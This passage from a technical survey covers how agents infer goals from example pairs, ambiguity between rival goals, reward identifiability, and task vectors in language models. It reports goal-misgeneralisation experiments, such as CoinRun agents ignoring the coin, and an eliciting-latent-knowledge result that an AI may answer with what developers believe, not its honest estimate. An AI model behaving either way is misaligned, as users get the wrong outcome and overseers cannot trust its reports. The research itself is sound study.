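"Unpaired" can be misleading here, because someone still has to collect the same tasks from both bodies, even though GAMA doesn't require matching individual moments between runs. The variety of tasks matters too. Success on new tasks fell from 36% to 27% when He and colleagues kept only 20% of the recordings for each task, and to 18% when they instead kept only 20% of the tasks.

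### Settings that share only their structure

All these systems rely on some physical resemblance, such as a gripper and a hand closing on similar cups. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses analogies that lack it. In its main example, a parent explains to a child that a password is the "key" to an email account. A login page doesn't look like a door, and typing isn't like turning a key, but in both cases a barrier blocks access, only one specific thing removes it, and anyone who steals that thing can get in too.

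Nagy and colleagues treat the analogy as a partial MDP homomorphism, a mapping that has to preserve rewards and dynamics only for the states and actions that matter. "Locked, without the key" corresponds to "logged out, without the password", and fetching the key corresponds to recalling the password. The child uses the door as a template for a simplified model of the login page, and so doesn't have to build a model or search for a plan from scratch. For instance, the child can expect clicking "log in" without a password to be as useless as pushing a locked door.

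The same map could transfer a goal from one setting to another. If the example pair shows a locked door and then an open one, the corresponding goal for a logged-out account is an open inbox. Subtracting image encodings would be unlikely to find this goal, because the two scenes look almost nothing alike.

However, the parent helps by saying "The password is like a key", which gives the child one correspondence from which to infer the rest. An example pair doesn't state any correspondences, so the agent would have to search its past models for one that fits. Nagy and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the child already knows how the login page responds at a basic level and lacks only a useful way to summarise it.

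A partial map must also leave out whatever doesn't carry over. If an agent treats sharing a password like lending someone your only key, the map should leave out the fact that you no longer have the key. An analogy can also fail because of the surroundings. You can normally sit on a chair, but sitting on one that is on a museum pedestal has unwelcome consequences. Nagy and colleagues present a conceptual sketch without experiments, and say it remains open how an agent should balance reusing familiar structure against building something new when no clear analogy applies.

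### "Open the drawer", for an agent facing a shelf

Suppose the example shows a drawer opening, with its handle moving from 0.2 to 0.5, but the agent faces an open shelf with a red box on it. The agent should report that it can't find a matching goal, but the vector-based methods have no output for this.

The encoder from earlier outputs a handle's position and a colour, but it produces numbers for any image. Suppose it responds to the box and outputs (0.4, 1). Adding the example's difference of (0.3, 0) gives a target of (0.7, 1). The agent then looks for the closest state in its recorded images of this shelf, which show the box at 0.4, 0.65 and 0.9. These are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2 from the target, so the agent picks 0.65 and slides the box there. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a state unless the record is empty. GCB doesn't search, but its policy also outputs an action for every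 combination of state and example.

Robots that follow written instructions make similar mistakes. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot policy had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compares normal runs with runs in which a condition the task requires no longer holds. When the normal run succeeded and the altered one failed, the first 20 actions of the two runs had a mean similarity above 0.65 for every model tested.

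The obvious safeguard is to reject poor matches. HOST reuses a stored video only if its instruction and scene are similar enough to the new request, and otherwise asks for a new video. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that this worked over a wide range of thresholds, but they warn that similarity may not separate tasks that differ subtly. On the shelf, the best match was only 0.05 away, and a real drawer could easily be that far from its nearest recorded image. A stricter threshold would also reject good but distant analogies, such as the one between the door and the login page.

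Checking the analogy in reverse doesn't help a vector method either. In this check, the agent would treat its own start and inferred goal as an example, apply it to the first drawer and see whether the drawer opens. But the method sets the inferred goal's vector, ψ(ĝ), so that ψ(ĝ) − ψ(s) equals ψ(g_a) − ψ(s_a). Adding that difference to ψ(s_a) always gives ψ(g_a), so the check passes even for the shelf.

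Another approach is to ask whether the agent can reach the inferred goal. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish targets that can't exist in the agent's world from targets that exist but can't be reached from its current state. An open drawer in a shelf without drawers is an example of the former, and a whole radish after the agent has diced it is an example of the latter. They train an evaluator to estimate D(s, g), the number of steps to a target, with the update

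D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the attempt ends elsewhere. For an impossible target, repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity. The network outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, so the agent can reject a target that it is unlikely to reach in the time allowed.

Agents often train on goals taken from states they later reached, so an evaluator trained only on those goals would never encounter an impossible one. Zhao and colleagues also train theirs on targets proposed by the agent's own generator and on states from other attempts. In controlled experiments, their evaluator significantly reduced plans built on impossible targets. For the shelf, it could reject a picture of an open drawer, but it would probably accept the box at 0.65, a goal the agent can reach easily but that has nothing to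 do with the example.

To catch that error, the agent has to test whether the two settings behave alike. Ravindran and Barto's agent did something similar by updating the probabilities of eight candidate transformations after every step. Those probabilities always add up to 1, so one candidate ranks highest even if all eight are wrong. Adding "none of these" as a ninth candidate would fix this. Suppose all nine start out equally likely, each step has five possible outcomes, and "none of these" gives each outcome a probability of 0.2. If the agent sees an outcome to which all eight transformations gave the minimum probability of 0.01, "none of these" becomes 20 times as likely as any one of them. The agent could then stop, although it would have to try a few actions first.

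Abstaining is easier with symbolic goals. If the goal is open(drawer) and the scene contains no drawer, the planner has no object to apply it to, so it can't return a plan. This is an advantage of hand-written predicates, as long as the vision system doesn't mistake a shelf for a drawer.

The right response also depends on why the goal doesn't fit. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots that should sometimes decline, separates several cases that apply equally well when the goal comes from an example. The drawer may be missing or physically blocked, the task may need an ability the robot lacks, or the drawer may already be open. A drawer that seems to be missing may also just be out of view. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation task, the agent has to explore the region named in the instruction before it reports that the target isn't there.

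*VLN-NF* created such cases by replacing the target in a valid instruction with something plausible but absent, then using a vision-language model to confirm that it was missing. An experimenter could adapt this to example pairs by keeping the example of the opening drawer, removing the drawer from the agent's scene, and counting "no counterpart" as the correct answer. The test would also need scenes with a drawer, because otherwise an agent that always gave that answer would get a perfect score.

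## Why can one example stand for several goals, and what settles which is meant?

Even when the agent's setting has a clear counterpart to the example, the example may not determine what the person wants. The two drawers from earlier hid this problem because both had a travel of 0.3. Suppose the agent's drawer still has its base at 0.6 but a travel of 0.4, so its handle can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. The example again shows a handle moving from 0.2 to 0.5, and it could mean at least three things:

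- "Open the drawer fully" puts the handle at 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.
- "Move the handle by 0.3" puts it at 0.9.
- "Put the handle at 0.5", perhaps to line it up with a neighbouring drawer, is impossible, because 0.5 is behind the closed position.

The two pictures in the example look the same whichever of these the person had in mind.

### Which examples narrow it down

Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "open fully", 0.3 for "move by 0.3" and 0.2 for "handle at 0.5". Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that the corresponding goal would have produced what the agent saw, then rescales the results to add up to 1. All three goals would have left the example's handle at 0.5, so the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

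Other drawers would have been more informative. This table shows where each drawer's handle would end up under each goal if the drawer starts shut. Drawer A is the one in the original example.

| Drawer | Base | Travel | Open fully | Move by 0.3 | Handle at 0.5 | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
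| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.49 |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The last column gives the average information the agent can expect from each drawer before it sees where the handle stops.

Suppose the person adds drawer B as a second example and leaves its handle at 0.5. That rules out "move by 0.3", which would have left it at 0.4. The other two goals keep their relative weights, so "open fully" rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and "handle at 0.5" to about 0.29. If the person then pulls drawer D to 0.7, only "open fully" remains.

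The number of examples matters less than whether the rival goals lead to different results in them. Drawer D alone would have been enough to show which goal was meant, while a hundred examples with drawers like A would not have changed the probabilities.

People also don't stop a handle at exactly the right place. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, drawer B no longer completely rules out "move by 0.3". The three probabilities become 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27, and drawer D then raises "open fully" to about 0.99. If two goals differ by less than the usual error, a single example does little to tell them apart.

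The agent could also use the fact that its own drawer can't reach 0.5. If the person would only ask for something possible, the original example leaves a probability of 0.625 for "open fully" and 0.375 for "move by 0.3", and the agent can use drawer B to tell which of the two is meant. But the person may never have looked at the agent's drawer, in which case they could have meant the impossible goal.

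Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals on the list. "Open the drawer by at least 0.3" fits all three examples but isn't on the list. An agent can therefore be 99% sure of a wrong goal because nobody thought to list the right one.

### Why a better representation doesn't help

Every method for inferring goals computes some function of the agent's state and the example pair. Suppose that, of the people who show this pair for this drawer, 50% want the drawer fully open, 30% want the handle to move by 0.3 and 20% want the handle at 0.5. Then no method, even one with a perfect encoder, can be right more than half the time, because its input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes these people.

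The encoder determines which goal is inferred, without anybody noticing. Two encoders can describe both drawers correctly and still lead to different goals. If the encoder records the handle's position, the example's difference is 0.3 and the inferred goal is 0.9. If it records what fraction of the drawer is open, the difference is 1 and the inferred goal is 1.0.

When an agent learns its encoder, the training objective determines which features count. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train theirs on rewards and dynamics, so a feature counts if it affects when the agent earns its reward. Suppose the gripper already holds the handle and moves it by 0.01 per step. The example and the task of moving the agent's handle by 0.3 then both take 30 steps, so the exact distance between them, as derived earlier, is 0. Opening the drawer fully takes 40 steps and is about 7.1 away from the example. A perfectly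 trained encoder would therefore match the example to "move by 0.3", although most people in this scenario want the drawer fully open. Training on more recordings of the same kind would only reinforce that match.

Data can help if it records what people meant. An agent that has seen many requests along with the results people accepted could learn that "open fully" is the most common meaning. Its success rate would rise from 30% to 50%, but it would still fail everyone who wanted something else.

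### How much behaviour reveals about a reward

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert and tries to recover the reward function behind the expert's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a learner cannot find out even with unlimited data.

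They describe a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function R* and returns what the learner sees. The learner may settle on any reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). They describe the use of the learned reward as another function, g. The data are good enough for that use exactly when

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

For the drawers, f gives the handle position at the end of the example, and g gives the correct handle position in the agent's own drawer. All three goals have an f of 0.5, but g is 1.0 for one, 0.9 for another and undefined for the third, so the condition fails. If the agent faced an exact copy of drawer A, g would be 0.5 for all three goals, and it wouldn't matter which one the agent inferred.

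Some ambiguity is always harmless. A reward of 2 for a fully open drawer leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 1. A designer can also reward the agent for progress, as long as the agent loses that reward when it slips back. Without that penalty, it could collect reward forever by opening and closing the drawer. Abel and Ho compare such rewards to two sentences with the same meaning. Ambiguity between the three drawer goals can matter, because they require different actions for some drawers.

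Skalse and colleagues also compare sources of data. A learner that sees every optimal action in every state can recover the reward up to changes that leave those optimal actions the same. It learns less if it sees only recorded runs by an optimal expert, because in states the expert never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make leaving the expert's route attractive.

An example pair contains even less information than a run, because it keeps only the run's start and end. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source. But even a full video of drawer A opening would not show which of the three drawer goals is meant.

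Combining sources helps if each reveals something the other doesn't. Drawer B separates "move by 0.3" from the other two goals, and drawer C separates "open fully" from the other two, so together they identify the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. They add that most kinds of data from one fixed environment seem to leave similar questions open, so a learner may gain more from data from several environments. Drawers with different bases and travels count as different environments here.

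Their results are least encouraging when a learner takes its reward to a new environment. They note that if the two environments share few reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Drawer A's handle covers 0.2 to 0.5 and the agent's handle covers 0.6 to 1.0, so they share no positions.

Smaller differences can cause the same problem. Suppose a pull always leads to state x in the example's setting but to state y in the agent's. The learner has no data on the reward for reaching y by pulling, so every value fits equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward for all actions whose outcomes change in this way can be arbitrary if the learner's data determine the reward no better than a table of action values would.

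This is a worst-case result that relies on rewards that may depend on the next state. It concerns what the data guarantee, so an algorithm that prefers simple goals may do much better in practice. But the analysis also assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, which real learners lack.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its designer writes a correct reward function. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

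Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

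The training levels had the same defect as drawer A. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour in every level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

More than one wrong goal also fits the behaviour, since the agent might have learned to approach the wall instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the part of its network that estimates value gave the highest values just before the wall, so the agent's actions and its value estimates fit different goals.

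Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell a wrong goal from poor skill. They compare how well goal-directed models and models with fixed reactions and no goal explain an agent's path. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random.

Varying the coin's position only a little in training can be enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which this happened when the training coins lay anywhere in the last 20% of the level. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to find cheese in one corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the region with the cheese was quite large.

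These experiments are several years old and used small networks, but newer work has measured the problem more closely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a *distinguishing* level as one in which an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one. The researchers varied the share of these levels in training. In two of their three tasks, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

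They explain that if the best possible score on each level is 1 and distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may well produce that agent.

When training leaves the goal open, something else determines which goal the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026) studied what that is in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on another object, which gave 108 agents in total. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

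The agents had never trained on choosing between two goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the new goal had none of the preferred features.

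Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference. After training to reach a yellow line, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so we can't assume that agents generally favour shape or colour. Brown and Young used only one kind of network and one training run for each sequence of goals. They also found that a simple model of the preferences worked nearly as well when it ignored the order of training. Still, their results suggest that two agents could interpret the same example differently because they had practised different tasks.

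### Choosing examples that separate the goals

The direct remedy is to show cases in which the rival goals require different actions, such as drawer D or a coin in the middle of the level. The CoinRun results suggest that a small share of such cases can help a lot. But somebody has to think of the rival goals first. A person would choose drawer D over drawer A only after realising that "fully" and "by 0.3" might be confused.

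Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate part of this search. An agent's *regret* on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score. Their methods search for levels with high regret and train the agent on them more often. An agent that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels, and nobody has to name the corner as a rival goal.

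This worked in most tests. For the maze with cheese in one corner, every version of the method led to the right goal when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When given the exact best possible scores, the most flexible version succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests, because it rarely found how high the best score was.

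Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the method also needs a correct reward on every distinguishing level. That reward is missing when a goal is given by analogy, because anyone who could score the agent on drawer D would already have to know whether 0.7 or 0.6 was right. The method can help while engineers build an agent in a simulator, but the finished agent can't use it to work out what a new person means by a new example.

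New experience without rewards has a similar limit. *CoinRun* (2023) presents an agent called ACE that kept learning on levels with the coin in new places and no reward information, and reports that it pursued the coin. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but not which one the designer wants, so the preference for the coin has to come from somewhere else in the method.

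An agent could also infer something about the goal from the person's choice of example. Suppose the person can show drawer B or C and picks whichever leaves fewer possible goals, choosing at random if they tie. If the person wanted the agent's drawer fully open, they would show C, because its handle would stop at 0.6, which leaves only that goal possible. If they wanted the agent's handle at 0.5, either drawer would leave two possible goals, so they might show B.

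Now the agent sees drawer B with its handle at 0.5. If it ignores why the person chose that drawer, its best guess is "open fully", with probability 0.71. But someone who wanted the drawer fully open would have used drawer C, so the agent should conclude that this person wants the handle at 0.5. This reasoning assumes that the person chose the drawer to make the goal clear. If they simply used the nearest one, "open fully" was the better guess, and the agent's conclusion is wrong 71% of the time.

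*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that people keep a feature steady if they care about it. Suppose someone fully opens five drawers whose maximum travel ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. The distance pulled varies, but the fraction of the maximum stays at 1, which suggests that the fraction matters. The robot uses such patterns to find the features that the demonstrations leave unclear, and then tells the person which ones they are.

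One example pair isn't enough for this, because a single case has no variation. The method also assumes that people attend to the same features throughout a session, and that the features vary independently, which they often don't. In the user study, no single kind of feedback suited everyone, and some participants found that exact information about what had confused the robot took more thought to use.

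### A few words, or a question

The short phrases "all the way", "by the same amount" and "level with this one" each pick out one of the three goals. But people often leave such phrases out, as in "open it like this".

*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a demonstration to complete an ambiguous instruction. In its example, a person says "Stay away" without saying from what. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for an instruction that explains the difference. If the person's path bends away from the table, the completed instruction might be "Stay away from the table". The words and the movement together resolve an ambiguity that neither could resolve alone, but the completed instruction is still a guess.

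It also depends on the path, which an example pair doesn't include. The agent can at most compare the end state with the end states other goals would have produced, and that comparison is useless for drawer A.

If the agent can't tell which goal is meant, it can keep several in mind and begin with an action that suits more than one. Pulling the drawer to 0.9 completes "move by 0.3" and is most of the way to "open fully". The person can then say "further" or leave it. The order matters more when an action is hard to undo. If a carrot might have to be in strips or in dice, the agent should cut strips first, because it can still dice the strips later.

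The agent can instead ask which goal is meant. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) traces the development of this research. Early systems asked for more information when several objects fitted a description. Later ones chose a question about an attribute that would distinguish the remaining candidates, and researchers then studied when a question is worth asking. One system, CLARA, first classifies a command as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. The drawer example would be hard to classify this way, because the request is infeasible under only one of its meanings.

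The information measure from the table also applies to questions. "Should the drawer be fully open?" gives 1 bit, since the agent expects "yes" half the time. "Should the handle move as far as in the example?" gives 0.88 bits, and "Should it end up in the same place?" gives 0.72. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) combines this measure with how easily people can answer, and favours short questions about a single visible attribute such as colour or shape. Most people can say whether they want a drawer fully open, but few could say whether the handle should be at 0.9.

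Whether the agent should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with an interruption. If it doesn't ask, its best guess is "open fully", which is wrong half of the time. If it asks whether the drawer should be fully open and hears "no", its best guess becomes "move by 0.3", which is wrong 40% of the time. It hears "no" only half of the time, so asking reduces the overall risk of error from 50% to 20%. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption would be less than 30% as bad as a mistake. The agent could reasonably just open a drawer and see whether anybody objects, but it can't do that with the only radish in the kitchen, because it couldn't undo a mistake.

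The agent also has to detect when it is unsure. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model gives every available behaviour a probability, based on the person's instruction and the behaviour's likely outcome. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks a question. As with the candidate transformations earlier, the list of behaviours needs a "none of these" option.

A robot might find out how far its drawer can open by moving its camera, and it needs to know this before it can tell 0.9 from 1.0. But it still has to ask what the person prefers, because that isn't visible anywhere in the room.

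### A test that separates the goals

An agent can have a high success rate while pursuing the wrong goal. If every drawer in a test opens by exactly 0.3, "open fully" and "move by 0.3" require the same movement, and an agent that confuses them can get a perfect score. If the two goals differ in only 1% of the test scenes, the same agent can still score 99%. The experimenter therefore has to report success on those scenes separately.

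For the three drawer goals, the agent's test drawer could have its base at 0.4 and a travel of 0.5. "Open fully" then ends at 0.9, "move by 0.3" at 0.7 and "handle at 0.5" at 0.5. The agent can reach all three positions, and they are far enough apart that a small slip of the gripper wouldn't turn one into another. The test could run as follows:

1. The experimenter gives the agent a picture of each of the three end positions in turn. This measures how often it can carry out each goal when it knows what the goal is.
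2. The agent receives drawer A as its example, many times and with different colours and distractors. Since the example fits all three goals, there is no correct answer, but the distribution of final handle positions shows which goal the agent assumes by default.
3. The agent receives drawer D with its handle at 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5, equally often. The correct answers are now 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5.
4. If the agent can ask questions, the experimenter counts how often it asks in steps 2 and 3. It should ask about drawer A and not about drawer D.

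In step 3, an agent that always opens the drawer fully would be right in a third of the attempts, as would one that always moves the handle by 0.3. An agent that follows the example should change what it does when only the end of the example changes. The results of step 1 show how many of its remaining errors come from poor control of the arm.

The test covers only the rival goals that the experimenter thought of. An agent whose goal is "open by at least 0.3" could pass part of it by luck. It might pull the handle to 0.9 whenever drawer D ends at 0.7, which would look like "open fully".

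An experimenter could ask the agent which goal it has inferred, but training it to answer honestly raises the same problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe directly. The system could learn to give its own best estimate or whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, both strategies produce the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee that it learns the honest strategy, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent's report may still be useful evidence, but the experimenter has to check it against what the agent does in scenes where the possible goals call for different actions.

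## Do large pretrained models infer the analogous goal without a purpose-built representation?

Large language models can infer simple tasks from examples, although they are pretrained only to predict text. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". This is called in-context learning because the model's weights stay fixed and it infers the task from the examples in the prompt alone.

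A prompt that gives solved cases followed by a new input poses the same problem as a goal given by analogy. Each solved case is an example pair, with the input as its start and the output as its end. The new input corresponds to the agent's own state, and the model has to supply the missing end. Unlike the agent, the model usually gets several pairs instead of one, and it only has to name the end, not bring it about. It can still answer wrongly, because it may have misread the task or may not know a fact the answer depends on, such as the colour of corn.

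Examples can also help without showing how inputs and outputs are related. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) shuffled the outputs in their prompts, so that each country, for instance, was paired with a random capital. They used only questions that the models had answered correctly with ten properly paired examples. Averaged over six tasks, the open models GPT-J and Llama 2 70B answered 39.1% and 52.3% of these questions correctly with shuffled examples, compared with 5.5% and 8.2% with no examples. GCB's test lacked a control like this.

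### Extracting a task as a vector

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Its layers update these vectors one after another, and components called attention heads move information between tokens. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model condenses the examples into a single one of these vectors:

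1. They gave the model the examples, followed by an unrelated input such as "Plum →".
2. They recorded the last arrow's vector after a chosen layer and called it the *task vector*.
3. They started again with only the real input, "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the task vector.
4. They let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The first run uses an unrelated input because a vector taken from the real prompt could already contain the answer for corn. The second run has no examples, so the model's only information about the task comes from the task vector. Over 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this method preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompts. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

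Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Todd and colleagues built a similar vector from attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts that the model had solved. Then they ran prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 most influential of 448 heads and summed their average outputs for the task to get a *function vector*. To use it, they added it to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers.

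Without any examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Across 20 other prompt layouts, GPT-J averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, although accuracy varied a lot between layouts. In sentences that began "When I think of the word…", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

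### Is this the same as adding a difference?

Both methods add a vector, but the sum means something different in each. This table compares them with GCB:

| Step | Vector difference | GCB | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the example | ψ(g_a) − ψ(s_a), from one pair | φ(s_a, g_a), from one pair | Average head outputs over many prompts, each with several pairs |
| Combine it with the new case | Add it to ψ(s) | Give it to the policy together with ψ(s) | Add it to the last token's vector |
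| Get the result | The sum represents the goal | The policy picks an action | The remaining layers compute the answer |

The difference from "hot" to "cold" is the negative of the difference from "cold" to "hot", so adding one constant difference can't turn both words into their opposites. Yet with a single function vector, GPT-J gave the right antonym 48.2% of the time. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, and Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. It is therefore more like GCB's φ(s_a, g_a) than like a displacement, and it probably can't make the model do anything the later layers haven't already learned.

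Function vectors can sometimes be added to one another. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and combined the vectors of three simple tasks:

last item's capital = copy last item + first item's capital − copy first item

In GPT-J, this combination gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the full task and 32% for an ordinary prompt with ten examples. When the task was to translate the last item into French, the combination succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary prompt. It beat the ordinary prompt on three of eight such tasks. Devin and colleagues had to train their plan vectors to add up, whereas the vectors in GPT-J sometimes did so without such training.

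### Tasks that run in both directions

A single vector fails more clearly when the task depends on which kind of input the model receives. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mixed tasks with their own reverses. For letters, the examples might be "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", so the model has to switch the case of whatever it receives. These are accuracies in per cent for Llama-7B with ten examples:

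| Two-way task | Ordinary prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100 | 55 |
| English and Italian | 70 | 47 |
| Verbs with and without "-ing" | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 76 | 51 |
| Antonyms | 83 | 73 |
| Copying letters | 100 | 98 |

The task vectors for changing case in one direction gave the correct output 91% and 99% of the time. On the two-way task, the model still produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case.

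Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In their simplified model, one example can only produce a rank-one map, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector u. Suppose such a map turns x into y and y back into x. Then x and y are both multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The map therefore either copies x or reverses its sign. This fits the two tasks at the bottom of the table if antonyms are roughly opposite vectors.

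The proof covers transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, so for Llama it is only an explanation that fits the results. The results also don't rule out that some other vector, found in another way, would make the model switch case.

The same problem would arise with a drawer. Suppose a person wants the agent to open the drawer if it is shut and shut it if it is open, and gives one example of each. The handle moves by +0.3 in one example and −0.3 in the other, so an agent that averaged the differences would get zero and leave its drawer alone. The agent has to keep the two examples separate, or at least store what to do in each state.

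Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt with a few examples. With four examples, this raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%. The gain is small and not entirely certain, since the standard deviations were about 1 point.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors that emerge naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the query. It proposes an additional training loss that makes them stronger and independent of the query. This loss reintroduces some of the purpose-built training that language models had seemed not to need.

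### How several examples combine

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model forms one function vector from several examples. The researchers let the last token receive information from only one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples produced most of the full vector's effect.

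The weights depend partly on how informative an example is. In a capitalisation task, "A → A" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, whereas "c → C" is not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, and the heads that form the function vector attended more to the unambiguous ones. This happened even when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, but the effect was stronger without the block. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

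An agent that worked this way would give more weight to the drawer example that distinguishes "open fully" from "move by 0.3" than to one that fits both. None of the agents described so far has been shown to do this.

Researchers disagree about whether these vectors represent the task or just the form of the answer. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue that they represent the form. They took vectors from prompts for one task and put them into prompts for another. Replacing a single token's vector never switched the task, in any of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers. When they replaced the vectors of all the example outputs, a model shown examples of repeating a word capitalised the word instead in 94% of attempts. But the average success rate over all 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%. The replacement never worked between a task that capitalised a word and one that capitalised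 it and added a full stop.

The first result may not contradict Hendel and colleagues, because the two studies replaced vectors at different tokens. Cheng and Zhang replaced those at the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, while Hendel and colleagues replaced the one at the arrow just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that vectors that transfer a task tend to form only at such key tokens, in its case the colons before the answers. So Cheng and Zhang may have tested the wrong tokens.

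Todd and colleagues' results also suggest that function vectors contain more than the form of the answer. They decoded each vector into a ranking of likely words and built a new vector to match the top 100. Accuracy fell from 83.2% with the original vector to 58.1% with the new one for capitals, where those words are mostly city names, and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Cheng and Zhang tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and used only ten inputs for most pairs of tasks, so their broader conclusion is tentative.

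### Puzzles with one correct answer

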